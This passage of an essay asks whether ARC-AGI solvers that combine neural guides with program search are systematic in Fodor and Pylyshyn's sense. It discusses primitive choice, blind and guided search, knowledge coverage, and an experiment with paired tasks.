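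A more serious objection is that people choose the primitives after looking at ARC tasks. Wind's functions, for example, came partly from evaluation tasks he had solved by hand. If the programmer has already identified the useful parts, the solver may deserve little credit for combining them.

However, Fodor and Pylyshyn apply systematicity to how words combine, not to vocabulary. Someone can know what "cat" means without knowing "deciduous conifer", so words are learned one by one, like entries in a phrase book. By that standard, a solver can be systematic even if a person chose all its primitives. The choice does matter for Chollet's measure of intelligence, where built-in knowledge counts as priors.

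Chollet applied a similar rule to tests of commercial models in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. That rule would exclude a DSL designed for ARC grids, however well its parts combined.

The size of the primitives does affect systematicity. Suppose a programmer replaces `hflip` with `mirror`, the one-step primitive from the second section. The solver can still do the mirror task, but may have no way to put the reflection on the left. With `hflip` and `hstack`, it needs only to swap two arguments:

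```
reflection on the right    hstack(x, hflip(x))
reflection on the left     hstack(hflip(x), x)
```

A language with 400 large primitives, each written for one training task, would be close to a list of stored solutions. A program could still combine the primitives, but few combinations would be useful.

Library learning can add large operations without this loss, because the small ones stay in the language. However, Alford and colleagues left finding inverses for newly learned operations to future work. Without an inverse to undo a new operation, their two-way search can use it only when working forwards.

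### A machine that tries everything

A solver with no proposal model can run every program with one level of nesting, then every program with two levels, and so on, until one fits the demonstrations. With the five-primitive language from the first section, it can't finish the second level without trying both of the mirror programs above. It has the kind of mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since reaching one arrangement of the parts guarantees reaching the other.

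The guarantee covers only the levels the machine finishes. There are 16,836 programs with up to three levels of nesting and about 567 million with up to four. If time runs out partway through a level, the machine may have tried one arrangement and not the other.

A limit on length is less of a problem for systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn say it wouldn't be surprising if a mind could draw a short inference but not a much longer one of the same logical type. Their argument is about minds that can think one thought but not another with the same parts arranged differently.

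This machine is as systematic as a solver with limited time can be, but extremely inefficient. On Chollet's account, blind search needs no intelligence, so a system can be systematic without being intelligent. This casts doubt on whether the argument for hybrids can conclude that they "reason".

Unlike a person, this machine tries the same programs in the same order on every task, and the demonstrations affect only when it stops. Alford and colleagues agree that solving ARC tasks is fundamentally a search, but say that a solver has to use visual cues in the grids to reason towards the solution. In their two-way search, undoing `hstack` leaves a smaller grid to explain, and that grid affects what the solver does next.

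On this view, the number of programs a solver tries doesn't determine whether it reasons. A solver that tries 5,000 programs and learns something from each failure has a better claim to be reasoning than one that works through a fixed list and finds the answer on its tenth try. Responding to the task isn't enough to count as reasoning, because the response can rest on the wrong cue, like the decimal point that misled the text-editing network of Vijayakumar and colleagues.

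### A composition and its mirror image

The opposite case is a solver whose guide works well on one combination and fails on the same operations in reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* contains a good example. One of its training tasks shifts a grid to the right and then flips it left to right. One of its test tasks does the flip first, which gives a different result:

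```
Shift, then flip    [1,2,3] -> [0,1,2] -> [2,1,0]
Flip, then shift    [1,2,3] -> [3,2,1] -> [0,3,2]
```

The training set also contained the shift and the flip as separate tasks, and both orders of a similar pair, an upward shift and a top-to-bottom flip. The network still solved none of the ten test examples when it always took its most probable step. With a search, it solved 80%. If it had learned the order in its training data, the network without search was like a speaker who understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

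Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this problem in a footnote about associationism, the theory that the mind learns by linking ideas that occur together. Such learning changes only the probability of moving from one mental state to another. They argue that it can't produce systematicity even if the states have parts, because it has no way to use those parts. They say the philosopher David Hume got around this by adding imagination, which takes old ideas apart and recombines them, such as a horse and a horn to make a unicorn.

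A proposal model is close to what they describe, since it learns probabilities for the next step in a structured program. The search plays the role of Hume's imagination by trying combinations to which the network assigns low probability. The jump from 0% to 80% fits their account well, but it comes from only one pair of operations. The experiment also didn't include a network trained on constantly changing rules, which might have relied less on the search.

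The search can make up for a poor guide only if it has enough time. Suppose a guide gives each correct step of a two-step program a probability of 0.9 in the familiar order and 0.02 in the reverse order. A best-first search then finds the familiar program on its first try but could need 2,500 tries to find the reversed one, by the 1/*p* limit from the third section. A solver limited to 1,000 tries may solve only the familiar task, but with 10,000 tries it will solve both.

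Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably treat the shortage of time as separate from the solver's underlying ability. They observe that people often understand more sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge of the language was not what limited them.

With a cut-off, however, extra time won't bring back a step that the search has discarded. Even GridCoder 2's restarts, which raised the probability of some first steps, didn't directly restore discarded later steps.

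Designers can remove such gaps by alternating between the guide's list and an unguided list that puts short programs first. A language with 34 primitives has 1,190 programs of one or two steps, ignoring arguments, so the solver will reach all of them within 2,380 tries, whatever the guide predicts. For programs of up to four steps, the limit is about 2.75 million tries. The guide can help the solver find familiar combinations sooner, but unfamiliar ones may take up to about twice as many tries as they would without a guide.

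### Proposals that reflect earlier reading

When a large language model guides the search, it is hard to know which combinations of operations are new to it. A correct program might come from putting familiar operations together, or from something very similar in the training data.

Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on their knowledge. They think these systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining data cover the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check the answers. A solver that writes programs can check them against the demonstrations. Harnesses can make a model more reliable, but the model still needs enough knowledge of the domain. People's reasoning, they say, isn't limited by knowledge in the same way, so AI researchers still need methods that separate reasoning from knowledge.

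Chollet and colleagues cite the performance of AI reasoning systems on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a 2025 programming championship. These successes fit their thesis, but we would also expect them if the systems had a general reasoning ability. Tests in domains that the training data barely cover would be more informative. However, Chollet and colleagues don't give an independent measure of coverage, and if failure is the only sign that knowledge is missing, no result could count against their thesis.

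The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize had measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, at a total cost of $26,000. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the model had become better at reasoning about unfamiliar games or its training had covered more games of this kind.

A solver can depend on knowledge and still be systematic. An English speaker also has to learn the words "John", "loves" and "girl" from experience. A language model that has read many programs that flip grids, and many that shift them, could be systematic if this always enables it to do both in either order. It would be unsystematic if it could handle only the combinations it had read. Chollet and colleagues credit models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and don't claim that they are this limited.

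In January 2026, they also predicted that reaching the accuracy required for the Grand Prize would be mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing it efficiently would take fundamental science and new ideas. Frieder's conclusion that no single component explains a top score supports the point about engineering.

But as Faisal reports, four teams reached the required accuracy within the contest's limits. This counts against the prediction about efficiency, at least as it applies to running a solver. The limits don't cover pretraining, so learning from little data could still require new ideas. The winning team's method is unclear and may include new ideas of this kind.

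### The language, the guide and the whole solver

If the programming language can express a flip followed by a shift, it can also express a shift followed by a flip. This doesn't guarantee that the hybrid can solve the tasks that need those programs, just as English grammar permits long sentences that nobody can follow. Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense is a connection between abilities, so the language can't have it alone, because it has no ability to solve tasks.

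A guide can be systematic to some degree, as the networks trained on changing rules appear to be. It doesn't need to be if the search corrects for its gaps. The systematicity that matters for solving tasks is that of the whole solver, which includes its cut-offs, its time limit and the way it chooses among programs that fit the examples.

That choice can create a gap even when the search has plenty of time. With two-column demonstrations, `colshift` has the same effect as `hflip`. Suppose a guide ranks `hflip` higher when the reflection is on the right and `colshift` higher when it is on the left. In both cases the search will stop at a program that fits the demonstrations, but it will get only one of the tasks right on a wider test grid. The blind machine wouldn't make this mistake if it always tried `hflip` before `colshift`.

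Even a fully systematic solver would have only some of the abilities ARC requires. Chalmers points out that combining parts is only one of many aspects of the mind, and matters relatively little for perception or categorisation. A solver that divides a grid into the wrong objects gains little from the ability to combine its operations in any order.

### Where researchers stand

Chollet has favoured hybrids for years. In October 2024, ARC Prize published the post "How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis". In his design, the network supplies only the intuition that guides the search, so the network doesn't have to be systematic as long as the search is.

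Case and Danger argue that symbolic systems fail outside their narrow domains, that neural ones generalise poorly beyond their training data, and that combining the two might overcome both problems. They list the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among the long-time advocates of such hybrids, citing his work from 2001. Their own combination of AlexNot and NVARC ran two complete solvers side by side, so its higher score isn't evidence that a network guides a search well.

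Jack Cole and his co-author Osman defended the neural approach in a 2025 paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. Chollet and colleagues gave the paper an honourable mention and cite it for MindsAI's solver, which came third that year without searching for programs. That result doesn't show whether the tasks the network solved fall into systematic groups.

Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote ConceptARC and the study of models' stated rules, has focused on how to test solvers. By the standards in that work, a solver should apply a concept in many variations and find the intended rule, whether it is a hybrid or a network.

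All these statements predate the contest results of December 4, 2026. Those results don't show which position is right, because systematicity depends on which tasks a solver gets right together, and a leaderboard gives only the number it gets right.

Researchers could measure how systematically a solver reasons by using pairs of tasks that combine the same operations in different arrangements. Suppose a solver gets 80% of the tasks right. If success on one task were independent of success on its partner, the solver would get both right in 64% of pairs and exactly one right in 32%. If it always solved both tasks or neither, it would get both right in 80% of pairs. The experiment would also need pairs of equally difficult tasks with no operations in common, since a solver tends to succeed on two easy tasks whether or not they are related.

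The views predict different results in this and similar experiments:

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit programs make a solver systematic | Paired tasks succeed or fail together, and more search time closes the remaining gaps | Gaps remain with unlimited time, although the language can express both rules |
| A network can be systematic without programs | Networks trained from many starting points solve both tasks in new pairs | Networks often solve one order and miss the other, even after varied training |
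| A hybrid is better than either of its parts | Guided search solves new combinations that the network and a blind search both miss at the same cost | The network or the blind search does equally well at the same cost |
| Current AI reasoning depends on knowledge coverage | Accuracy falls as related training material becomes scarcer, for tasks of equal difficulty | Accuracy holds up in domains that the training data barely cover |
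| High scores can hide a poor grasp of concepts | High-scoring solvers fail simple variations that people solve | High-scoring solvers handle the variations as well as people do |

The test of knowledge coverage requires a model whose full training data are available. Researchers could then count how often each operation and each combination appears, and compare the model's accuracy on combinations that never appear with its accuracy on common ones. If the model did equally well on both whenever its training data included the separate operations, knowing those operations would be enough for it to combine them in new ways. If it failed mainly on the combinations missing from its training data, it would be relying more on memorised combinations.
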